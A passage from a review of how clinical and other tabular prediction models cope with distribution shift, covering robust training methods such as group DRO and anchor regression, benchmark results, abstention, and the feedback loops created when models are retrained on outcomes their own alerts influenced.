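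Foundation models are a newer opaque option, which developers train on very large or varied datasets and users then apply to a particular task. The review describes a 2024 study by Guo and colleagues that used health records from 2.57 million patients. With few labelled cases, the foundation model ranked patients about 13% better than boosted trees, and it matched them with less than 1% of the labels. This could help after a sudden shift, when an owner has few recent outcomes. But the study reported little about calibration, and the review concludes that such models improved calibration only after local recalibration.

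*Beyond IID* (2026) compares foundation models for tabular data with older methods on 142 datasets. The foundation models need no training on the user's own data. They take labelled cases as input alongside the new cases to be predicted, so an owner can update them by replacing the stored cases. They were competitive on datasets with up to 100,000 training rows. They did worse at predicting later cases from earlier ones, mainly because 57% of the datasets for those tasks had more than 100,000 rows. Some of the researchers had helped to build the foundation models.

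Each test on later cases used all the earlier data for training, so the benchmark measures accuracy soon after an update, not how quickly it declines. It also doesn't measure how much predictions change when someone replaces the stored cases. The model's weights stay the same after such a replacement, so an owner could not learn why the predictions changed by inspecting them.

### Whether the accuracy gap justifies opacity

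Opaque models are usually no more accurate than transparent ones on ordinary tables of patient or customer data. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. Some recent medical studies also find no useful gap. In *Can machine learning support infection control measures by predicting carbapenemase-producing Enterobacterales colonization*, the best opaque model had an AUC of 0.598 and logistic regression 0.596. In *Construction and clinical validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model*, logistic regression did slightly better than two opaque models on a small sample of 152 later surgical patients.

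Where logistic regression falls behind, a more flexible transparent model can often make up the difference. On Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, the AUC was 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.858 for the additive model with pairs of inputs. On a much larger set of hospital readmissions, the AUCs were 0.752, 0.784 and 0.783, in the same order. The 1990s neural network may still have been slightly ahead of the additive model on the pneumonia data, since it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02.

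The hip-fracture study is the best recent case for an opaque model. After surgery, the boosted trees' lead of 0.036 means they correctly rank about four more of every 100 pairs of patients in which one died and one survived. Whether that justifies opacity depends partly on how much of the lead an additive model would have recovered, and Issa and colleagues did not test one. The benchmark in *Beyond IID* also leaves out additive models with curves. An owner should therefore compare an opaque model with a well-tuned additive one, on cases from after the training period, before deciding that opacity is justified.

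The case for opaque models is stronger for images, where deep learning has a large advantage, and perhaps for health records with very few labels. Rudin argues, however, that even image models can be made interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy. On tabular data, an owner who chooses an opaque model can still fit an additive model at each retraining and investigate the cases where the two models begin to disagree.

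## Training a model to withstand shift instead of updating it

Retraining can repair a model only after something has changed and there are enough new outcomes to learn from. Developers can instead try to build a robust model, which gives up some accuracy on current cases to lose less accuracy after a shift. This is worthwhile only if the shift is large, repairs are slow, and the developers have guessed roughly what will change.

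### A stable input or a shortcut

Models often rely on shortcuts, which are inputs that correlate with the outcome in the training data but may stop doing so later. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes an image classifier trained mostly on cows on grass and camels on sand, which may therefore label any animal on grass a cow. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain why models learn shortcuts even in easy tasks that don't require them. In a hospital, the shortcut might be a form that nurses fill in only when already worried about a patient.

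Suppose a model that uses only a stable input is always right for 80% of cases. A model that uses a shortcut input is right for 90% until the hospital changes how staff record that input, and then for 30% until someone retrains it. If the second model is out of date for a share $s$ of the time, its average accuracy is $90 - 60s$ percent, which falls below 80% once $s$ exceeds one sixth, or two months in a year. The table assumes one recording change a year, at the start of a month, and 1,000 cases a month.

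| Delay before retraining | Average accuracy, shortcut model | Its errors in a year | Errors of the stable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| 2 months | 80% | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 3 months | 75% | 3,000 | 2,400 |

So the shortcut model with fast retraining is the better choice if the delay is one month, but the stable model is better if it is three months. With two changes a year, the break-even delay falls to one month.

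If the worst month matters most, the stable model is better in every row, with 80% accuracy against 30%. The owner would have to retrain the shortcut model within about five days for it to average 80% in the month of the change. With a one-month delay in retraining, the stable model is the better choice if the owner gives the worst month more than one eleventh of the weight and the yearly average the rest.

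A lender that waits a year to learn which loans default can't retrain on new outcomes within two months, so it has more reason to prefer stable inputs than a hospital that learns its outcomes the same day. An owner who gets outcomes quickly can also keep the stable model as a backup for the shortcut model. A fall in the shortcut model's accuracy from 90% to 30% is obvious after about 20 outcomes, while retraining may need thousands. If the owner switches to the stable model after a week and has a retrained shortcut model 12 weeks later, average accuracy over the year is 86.5%, which is higher than either model achieves alone when retraining takes three months.

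The result depends heavily on how far accuracy falls when the shortcut fails. If accuracy fell only to 70%, the shortcut model would have to be out of date for more than half the year for the stable model to do better.

### Minimising the worst loss

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model $f_\theta$ to minimise its worst average loss over a set of distributions $\mathcal{U}$, instead of its average loss on the training data:

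$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} E_Q\big[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)\big]$$

In group DRO, the developer divides the training data into groups, such as age bands, regions or years, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains every possible mixture of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so training keeps adding weight to whichever group the model predicts worst. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients are over 80, and the two methods give these error rates:

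| | Patients up to 80 | Patients over 80 | All patients now | If 40% are over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8% | 28% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Group DRO | 11% | 16% | 11.5% | 13.0% |

Group DRO does better once more than a fifth of patients are over 80. To use it, the developer has to know which groups might grow. It gives no protection if a new treatment changes the risks within a group, because no mixture of the old groups contains that change.

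Other versions need no groups, and Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested two of them in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. One, called CVaR, minimises the average loss over the worst-predicted share of cases, such as the worst 10%. The other considers all distributions within a set distance of the training data. The developer has to choose the share or the distance, which means guessing the size of the future shift. When an outcome is rare, the patients who have it usually have the highest losses, so CVaR gives them extra weight. This can make the predicted risks too high, and the owner then has to recalibrate the model.

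### Anchor regression

Invariance methods look for relationships that hold in every environment, such as a hospital, region or time period, and assume they will hold in new ones. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because the developer has no data from the distribution the model will face.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed a method with a fairly simple formula in *Anchor regression* (2018). The "anchor" is a variable that records where the data differ, such as the hospital. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, give a version for a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$. Write $r_i = y_i - x_i\beta$ for the prediction error in case $i$, and $\bar r_e$ for the mean error among the $n_e$ cases in environment $e$. The method chooses the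 coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i r_i^2 + (\gamma-1)\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. Splitting each environment's squared errors into a variance and a squared mean gives the equivalent form

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} n_e\big[\text{Var}_e(r) + \gamma\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\big]$$

A larger $\gamma$ therefore puts a higher penalty on predictions that are too high on average in one hospital and too low in another.

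Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors prescribe them to severely ill patients, so their use predicts death, but the relationship can change with prescribing policy. Suppose one hospital gives them to 20% of its patients and another of the same size to 40%. A developer fits a model to data from both, with drug use as its only input, then applies it in a new hospital that gives the drug to 80% of patients. In all three hospitals, 30% of patients die, and the death rate is 30 percentage points higher among patients on the drug than among the others.

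| $\gamma$ | Coefficient for drug use | Mean predicted risk, new hospital | Brier score, original hospitals | Brier score, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 44% | 0.193 | 0.216 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 37% | 0.198 | 0.204 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 30% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Setting $\gamma$ to 25 reduces accuracy in the original hospitals but increases it by more in the new one. An unlimited penalty stops the model from using the input, which gives a worse Brier score than $\gamma = 25$ in both places.

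The method assumes that future shifts will go in the same directions as the differences between the training environments, and $\gamma$ sets how much larger they may be. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes an exact correspondence between $\gamma$ and the class of shifts the model can withstand. In the example, drug use at the new hospital is five times as far from the 30% average as it is at the original hospitals, and the penalty applies to squared errors, so a suitable $\gamma$ is about $5^2$, or 25. A developer who had never seen the new hospital would have to guess that value.

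### Leaving out unstable inputs

A developer who knows that an input's link to the outcome will change can drop that input and fit the model to the rest. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The new population has different skin tones, which changes how one symptom relates to the disease, so the model should not use that symptom. The model should keep the other symptom, which is informative, unless its link to the disease has changed too, in which case only the two causes are safe to use.

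Kostin and colleagues point out that a developer cannot tell which case applies from data on the old population, however much they have. The developer needs outside knowledge of what causes what and of what will change. Hospitals sometimes have this knowledge, for example when they plan to replace a scanner or withdraw a form. Signs of drift in the inputs are a poor substitute for it, as Kolla and colleagues found with the veterans' risk score.

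### Tests on real shifts

The early tests were discouraging. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator. The researchers compared ordinary training with group DRO and four invariance methods. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2016, treating each three-year block as an environment, and tested them on patients from 2017–2019. Ordinary training did slightly better in some comparisons and slightly worse in others.

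Newer data helped more than the invariance methods did. With ordinary training, extending the training period from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised the AUC by up to 0.049, though some of the gain may have come from having more patients. Giving some of the invariance methods data from up to 1,500 recent patients, without their outcomes, did not help either.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 methods on five datasets that change over time, including yearbook photographs, news headlines and records from the same Boston hospital. Performance fell by about 20% on average between the training period and later years, and no method was consistently better than ordinary training. The table shows results for the hospital tasks, with models trained on 2008–2013 and tested on later patients. IRM is meant to learn a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is best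 in every environment. CORAL makes the means and covariances of the learned representation similar across environments.

| Method | AUC, death in hospital | Accuracy, readmission within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.729 | 61.3% |
| Group DRO | 0.769 | 56.1% |
| CORAL | 0.780 | 57.3% |
| IRM | 0.762 | 56.5% |

All three robust methods did better than ordinary training at predicting death and worse at predicting readmission. The better results for death may be due to chance, because the AUC from ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.09 across three training runs. The data also covered only two three-year blocks before the test period, which gave the methods very little evidence of what stays constant.

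TableShift, Gardner and colleagues' benchmark, has 15 prediction tasks on tabular data, including sepsis, hospital readmission and the repayment of home-equity loans. Its shifts are between groups such as regions, schools or types of insurance, not between years. None of the 19 methods tested consistently beat boosted trees. The robust methods tended to lose less accuracy under the shift, but only because they were less accurate before it. For example, a model that falls from 81% to 78% loses less than one that falls from 85% to 79%, but it is less accurate both before and after the shift.

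In TableShift, the accuracy gaps between data from before and after the shift were larger where the outcome's frequency had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7). Methods designed for such changes did not close the gaps and often reduced accuracy on both sets of data. A model owner who has some recent outcomes could try correcting the model's intercept instead.

Some of the difference in these comparisons may come from the type of model, because the robust methods in TableShift used neural networks, while the strongest ordinary models were boosted trees. TableShift also tested robust objectives with other network designs, and the overall pattern of results did not change.

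### Does accuracy before a shift predict accuracy after it?

Across TableShift's tasks and models, accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.81. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a strong correlation on several image datasets, though a weaker one for some artificial shifts and for images of tissue. Where this pattern holds, developers can prepare for shift simply by making models as accurate as possible on current data. It does not hold in the shortcut example, where the model with 90% accuracy before the change is far worse than the other one after it.

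*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that this pattern can reverse when a dataset contains both a shortcut and wrong labels, so that models with higher accuracy before the shift have lower accuracy after it. Wrong labels are common in medical records, so the result may matter there, although the experiments used images.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, arguing that many benchmarks show the pattern because their shifts don't affect the harmful shortcuts. In the cow example, using the background would improve a model's accuracy on new photographs of cows on grass, so the problem would show up only on photographs of cows on sand. On this view, ordinary training wins on such benchmarks partly because they leave out the shifts that robust methods are designed to handle.

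Averages can also hide the problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies groups of similar cases in widely used benchmarks for which the pattern breaks down. A hospital could therefore see good overall accuracy after a shift while a shortcut fails for one kind of patient. But the researchers searched specifically for such groups, so the finding doesn't show how often a model's owner would encounter one.

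### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariance methods often lose to ordinary training. The available data usually can't identify which inputs are stable, and even when the data can, the stable inputs may predict the outcome poorly. In the vasopressor example, the model made the same prediction for everyone once the drug was removed from it.

Whether a robust model is worth using also depends on the size of the shift. Across TableShift's tasks, the median fall in accuracy for the best boosted-tree model was about 5 percentage points. On a task with that fall, a robust model that started 10 points less accurate, as in the shortcut example, would still have been worse after the shift, even if the shift had not affected it at all. It might have been better on the home-equity loans, where accuracy fell by 23 points.

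Tuning can cancel a robust method's protection against shift. Developers usually choose the method's strength by testing it on data from the training period, where that protection has little value. In the Boston study, this led to settings so weak that they barely affected training. Stronger settings did not improve the results either, so poor tuning was not the whole explanation.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that when *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* tested 14 algorithms under the same conditions, most of the gains reported in earlier papers turned out to come from differences in evaluation. Newer methods do better on some image benchmarks. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training scored 83.8% on a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, IRM scored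 81.1%, and several newer methods scored between 85% and 87%. The two best were mixture-of-experts models, which combine several specialised networks, so the gain may come partly from network design.

For tabular data that change over time, improving ordinary training may be the more reliable approach. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) cites work by Cai and Ye showing that boosted trees stay competitive under such shifts if developers refine the training procedure. It also notes that methods for adapting to a new distribution usually need data from that distribution in advance. *Beyond IID* found that the choice of validation data mattered when the test cases came from later periods or new groups. Developers building a model for next year's patients should therefore choose its settings using data from a later period than the training data, which takes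 almost no extra work.

### Where robust training has helped

The best recent evidence for a robust method in medicine comes from Londschien and colleagues, who combined nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients. They used anchor regression, and a version of it for boosted trees, to predict kidney injury, circulatory failure and two laboratory values in hospitals left out of the training data. When predicting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, the boosted version reduced the mean squared error by about 1% for four of the databases and about 3% for a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are small, but for several databases, a hospital training its own model would have needed about twice as many patients to match the anchor model as to match the ordinary one.

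The gains were largest in the hospitals least like those in the training data, where the benefit should in theory be greatest. But the gains depend on choosing a good value of $\gamma$. When the researchers chose it by leaving out one training database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals. An owner would probably have gained less in those hospitals than the best results suggest. Because the shifts were between hospitals, the study is only indirect evidence about changes over time in one hospital.

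Londschien and colleagues also measured when a hospital should stop relying on a model from elsewhere. A hospital with very few local patients should use the outside model unchanged, one with more should refit that model to local data, and one with enough should train a new model on local data alone. For most of the adult databases, the outside data helped as much as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients would, and added nothing once the hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 of its own. For two of the tasks at the children's hospital, they helped only as much as about 100 local patients. After a sudden shift, a model's owner could reason the same way, treating the old records as the outside data.

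Kostin and colleagues propose a way to use incomplete knowledge of what will change. The developer trains several candidate models on old data, each with a different set of inputs that might be stable. When the first outcomes arrive after a shift, the procedure fits a new model to some of them and discards any candidate that disagrees too much with the new model. It then uses the other outcomes to choose among the remaining candidates or combine them. If no candidates remain, it uses the new model.

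In favourable cases this requires far less new data. For a linear regression with $d$ inputs, learning from new data alone takes a number of cases proportional to $d/\epsilon$ to bring the loss within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, while choosing among good candidates takes a number proportional to $d$. With 20 inputs and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, that is roughly 2,000 cases compared with 20, ignoring constants that could be large. The reduction is greatest after large shifts, because the candidates' losses then differ clearly. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably pick the best candidate if the differences are small relative to the number of new cases.

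A developer can also use a model pretrained on a large collection of health records. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* reports that the performance of such models declined less over time. This robustness comes from broad training data, so the developer doesn't have to specify the shift in advance.

### Declining unfamiliar cases

An owner who can't predict the next shift can let the model abstain, which means declining cases unlike its training data and passing them to a person or a simpler model. The software declines any case whose distance from the training cases exceeds a threshold. The owner might set the threshold so that 2% of past cases would have been declined. A later rise to 15% would also be a warning of shift.

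Suppose one of a hospital's five wards starts recording the shortcut input with a new code. The shortcut model is right for 90% of cases in the other four wards but only 30% in this one, so its overall accuracy falls to 78%. If it passes every case with the unfamiliar code to the stable model, overall accuracy is 88%. But if the ward keeps the old code and starts using it for different patients, the records may look normal. In that case, the shortcut model passes on no cases, and accuracy stays at 78%.

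The model's confidence does not reliably show whether a case resembles its training data. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves that a simple classifier that relies partly on a shortcut can assign any level of confidence to a case belonging to neither class, depending on the case's shortcut features. For example, a classifier that uses pasture to recognize cows could confidently label a photograph of an empty pasture "cow". The measure of distance therefore has to use the inputs themselves and should give enough weight to those that matter for the prediction.

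Abstention improves decisions only if the person or fallback model is more accurate on the declined cases than the original model. If the model still predicts unfamiliar patients' risks correctly, declining them wastes staff time. A sudden change that affects every ward, such as a pandemic, could make the model decline most patients just when staff have the least time to assess them. Patients from groups that were rare in the training data would lose the model's help more often than others. The owner should therefore check who the declined patients are and how well the fallback serves them.

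## Retraining on data that the model has influenced

Most of the shifts described so far had causes outside the model, but a useful model also causes shifts itself. Staff act on its predictions, and their actions change the outcomes that become training data for the next version. Retraining can then make the model worse because the old version helped staff change those outcomes.

### How a successful model can unlearn a risk

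Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year whose risk of a serious complication is 40% without preventive treatment and 20% with it. A model flags patients with a predicted risk above 30%, and doctors treat everyone it flags and nobody else. The hospital retrains the model each year on the previous year's records.

| Year | Predicted risk | Treated? | Observed risk | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
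| Before the model | none | No | 40% | 400 |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40% | 400 |

Each version fits its training data perfectly and is wrong by 20 percentage points the following year. A calibration check would therefore fail every year and seem to justify the next retraining. The hospital averages 300 complications a year, compared with 200 if it had kept the first model.

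Recalibration has the same problem. The treated patients are those with the highest predicted risks, so their good outcomes bring the calibration slope below 1, and correcting the slope lowers their predicted risks. Training on all the records so far doesn't help either, because the predicted risk approaches 30% but still rises above the threshold and falls back to it in alternate years.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) calls this practice naive updating and compares it to a country vaccinating against influenza, seeing few cases, and concluding that it no longer needs the vaccine.

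### What repeated retraining converges to

Doctors usually respond more gradually than in this example. Suppose they treat patients more intensively the higher the predicted risk $\hat p$, so that the actual risk is $0.4 - 0.5\hat p$. The first model predicts 40%. Yearly retraining then gives predictions of 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, which approach 26.7%. At that value the prediction equals the risk that results from acting on it, so further retraining changes nothing.

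Liley and colleagues prove that the predictions of successive model versions can end up alternating between two values instead of settling. This happens if, near the fixed point, each extra point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by a point or more.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a more general theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A model with parameters $\theta$ produces a distribution of data $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ once it is in use, and retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest loss $\ell$ on the data that the last version produced:

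$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\, E_{Z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

This procedure is repeated risk minimisation. A model is performatively stable if it is a fixed point, meaning that retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, when the parameters change by one unit. This distance is the least average distance that probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss, and a larger value means that the best parameters change less when the data change. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the parameters or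 the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

For a single predicted risk with squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1. In the gradual example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the error halves with each retraining, from 13.3 percentage points to 6.7 and then 3.3. In the threshold example, an arbitrarily small change in the prediction can move the actual risk by 20 points, so no finite $\varepsilon$ is large enough, and retraining never settles.

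The theorem is hard to apply because an owner rarely knows how staff or customers would respond to a different model. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami prove that reusing data from earlier rounds lets retraining converge on a wider class of problems, and often faster.

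### Why a stable model can be a bad one

In the gradual example, the stable model is perfectly calibrated, but 267 of the 1,000 patients have a complication each year when it is used. Only 200 did with the first model, which overestimated the risk, so choosing between the two by calibration would favour the model that leads to more complications.

The lowest prediction error doesn't guarantee good outcomes either. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and 0.3 percentage points more often for each point the forecast rises above that. The stable forecast is 64%, because the coin then lands heads 64% of the time. A forecast of 75% makes it land heads only 67.5% of the time, but the mean squared error is slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230) because a more lopsided coin is easier to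 predict. If heads meant death, the model with the lower error would cause more deaths. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and lowest-error models are close together when the model's influence is small, but neither stability nor low error measures whether the outcomes are good.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a centre reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who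 benefit most.

Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group is 20%. When the centre starts using the model and stops giving that group radiotherapy, the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because survival now differs more between the groups. Retraining then lowers the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours from 40% to 20%. The retrained model is well calibrated and stable, but some patients still die because they don't receive radiotherapy.

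Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases can occur in a simple setting with one yes-or-no input and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. They also prove that a model which is well calibrated before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, so it was useless for treatment decisions. If doctors start treating high-risk patients they previously left untreated, a fall in the AUC is a sign of benefit.

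Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical case in which retraining entrenches the harm. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save some such patients, the records can't show this because none of them receive it.

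### Hardt's stable-signal result

The condition for convergence fails when a model strongly influences its own data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still recover useful information in that case. The result assumes that the average outcome has a part $s(x)$ that does not depend on the model, called the stable signal, and a part proportional to the deployed prediction $h(x)$:

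$$E[Y|X=x] = s(x) + b\,h(x)$$

The coefficient $b$ is the strength of the feedback. It is positive if predictions reinforce themselves and negative if they prompt people to prevent the outcome. Hardt adds a regularization penalty of $\delta$ times the squared prediction to the usual squared error, so each retraining gives

$$h_{t+1}(x) = \frac{s(x) + b\,h_t(x)}{1+\delta}$$

Unless the first model is already at the fixed point, retraining converges exactly when $|b| < 1+\delta$, and the limit is $s(x)/(1+\delta-b)$. However strong the positive feedback, a large enough penalty makes the predictions converge to a multiple of the stable signal.

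Hardt's example is a website that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Suppose $b = 1.5$, $\delta = 2$, and the first model wrongly ranks video A above video B.

| Minutes | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable signal | 1 | 2 |
| First prediction | 3 | 1 |
| After one retraining | 1.83 | 1.17 |
| After two | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| After three | 0.96 | 1.29 |
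| Limit | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Actual viewing at the limit | 2 | 4 |

The better video moves ahead after three retrainings. Without the penalty, the predictions would grow without limit and A would stay ahead. But the penalty also shrinks the predictions by a factor of $1+\delta$, so the final ones are only a third of the actual viewing times. Hardt acknowledges that retraining recovers the ranking but not the size of the signal. The ranking may be enough for ordering videos, but a hospital that used such shrunken predictions to treat patients above a fixed risk would treat too few.

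Hardt also shows how to estimate the feedback from three successive versions, if the penalty is known. In the gradual hospital example, which has no penalty, the first three predictions are 40%, 20% and 30%. The second change is −0.5 times the first, so $b = -0.5$, and the untreated risk is $20 + 0.5 \times 40$, or 40%. The hospital could work this out without leaving anyone untreated.

This calculation works only if nothing else changes between versions. If the untreated risk fell to 36% before the third version, that version would predict 26%, and the calculation would give an untreated risk of 32%, lower than the true risk had ever been. Owners usually retrain because they suspect such a change. Hardt's convergence results allow for change over time, but the model may then keep adjusting to it without settling.

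The ranking result also requires the feedback to be equally strong for everyone. Suppose one group of patients has an untreated risk of 40% and responds well to treatment ($b = -0.8$), while another has a risk of 30% and no effective treatment ($b = 0$). Retraining without a penalty settles on predicted risks of 22% for the first group and 30% for the second, which reverses their order. The pneumonia models that gave asthmatics a low risk had learned a similar pattern from ordinary care.

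Hardt has a separate result for systems that act only on the ranking, in which the predictions are rescaled to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Its main version covers feedback that reinforces predictions, so it doesn't cover preventive treatment. Convergence can also be slow. If 90% of a video's clicks come from its displayed rank and 10% from its quality, each retraining removes about a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error takes about 22 retrainings.

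The results are theoretical, and most assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. They also require outcomes for every kind of case, but a lender that refuses all applicants above a certain risk never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

### Simulations with hospital records

The main medical evidence comes from simulations. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston and New York. They divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period, and simulated its use in the next. For a chosen share of the patients the model correctly flagged, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if an alert had led to successful treatment. They then retrained the model on the altered records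 and repeated the process.

When only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, one retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alert threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity, the share of survivors without an alert, fell from 44% to 27%, so false alarms would have risen from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The losses levelled off after two or three retrainings. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the version published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% in relative terms after one retraining.

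The size of this loss probably depends heavily on another assumption. Vaid and colleagues also relabeled as deaths 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly cleared, to represent neglect by staff who relied on it too much. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients die. Successful alerts then remove 45 deaths, and neglect adds about 40 among patients with low predicted risks. To keep catching 90% of deaths under the altered labels, the owner must lower the threshold enough to catch about 40 more, compared with only about 5 more without neglect. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining did harm even with no or minimal neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

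The evaluation of each version also used the altered outcomes. A model that correctly identified a patient's risk without treatment would therefore be counted as wrong if treatment succeeded, so some of the measured loss is due to the test rather than the model.

One model can also contaminate the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues used the New York records to simulate a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury and some of the deaths that would have followed. They then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. When half the correct kidney alerts succeeded, 185 of 1,074 deaths disappeared from the training data. The mortality model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%. A hospital might not look for this problem, because nobody there had used a mortality model before.

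This already happens in practice. Scotland's health service gives general practitioners a score called SPARRA, which predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that general practitioners could see version 3 of the score, and might act on it, while researchers were developing version 4.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

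A 2026 study in New Jersey shows how much a deployed model could affect later training data. The Epic Deterioration Index uses a patient's records to estimate their risk of becoming critically ill. RWJBarnabas Health set it up in 11 hospitals to alert rapid response teams automatically when a patient reached the highest-risk category. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) defines that category as a score above 60.

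Among the study's 23,132 high-risk patients, mortality fell from 23.1% before the rollout to 18.6% after it, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The share of hospital stays in which staff called a rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

The study is observational, so it cannot establish that the alerts caused the fall in deaths. The hospitals also trained staff and changed how they responded to alerts, and the researchers attribute the benefit to the alerts and these changes together. The raw figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the fall was 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so patients in the later period may have been somewhat less ill to begin with.

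If a developer retrained the index on the later records to predict death, it would predict 18.6% mortality for these patients. That would be right if care had improved for everyone regardless of the alerts. But if the alerts caused the whole fall, the risk without an alert would still be 23.1%, and the new version would underestimate it. The mortality figures are the same in both cases, so the developer could not tell from them which version to trust.

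### Holding out patients or randomising alerts

Liley and colleagues suggest that the hospital randomly choose some patients and not calculate a score for them. Their outcomes show the risk without the model's influence, so the owner can retrain on these patients' records alone. This also corrects for ordinary drift, since the records are recent.

Patients in the holdout group lose any benefit from the model. At a mortality of 23.1%, the group needs about 430 high-risk patients to provide 100 deaths, the lower end of the rule of thumb for validation mentioned earlier. If the alerts reduce mortality by 4.5 percentage points, about 20 of those patients would die who would have lived with the alerts. Refitting a model with many inputs would require a larger group. The data may also be imperfect, because doctors who have learned from the alerts may treat held-out patients differently.

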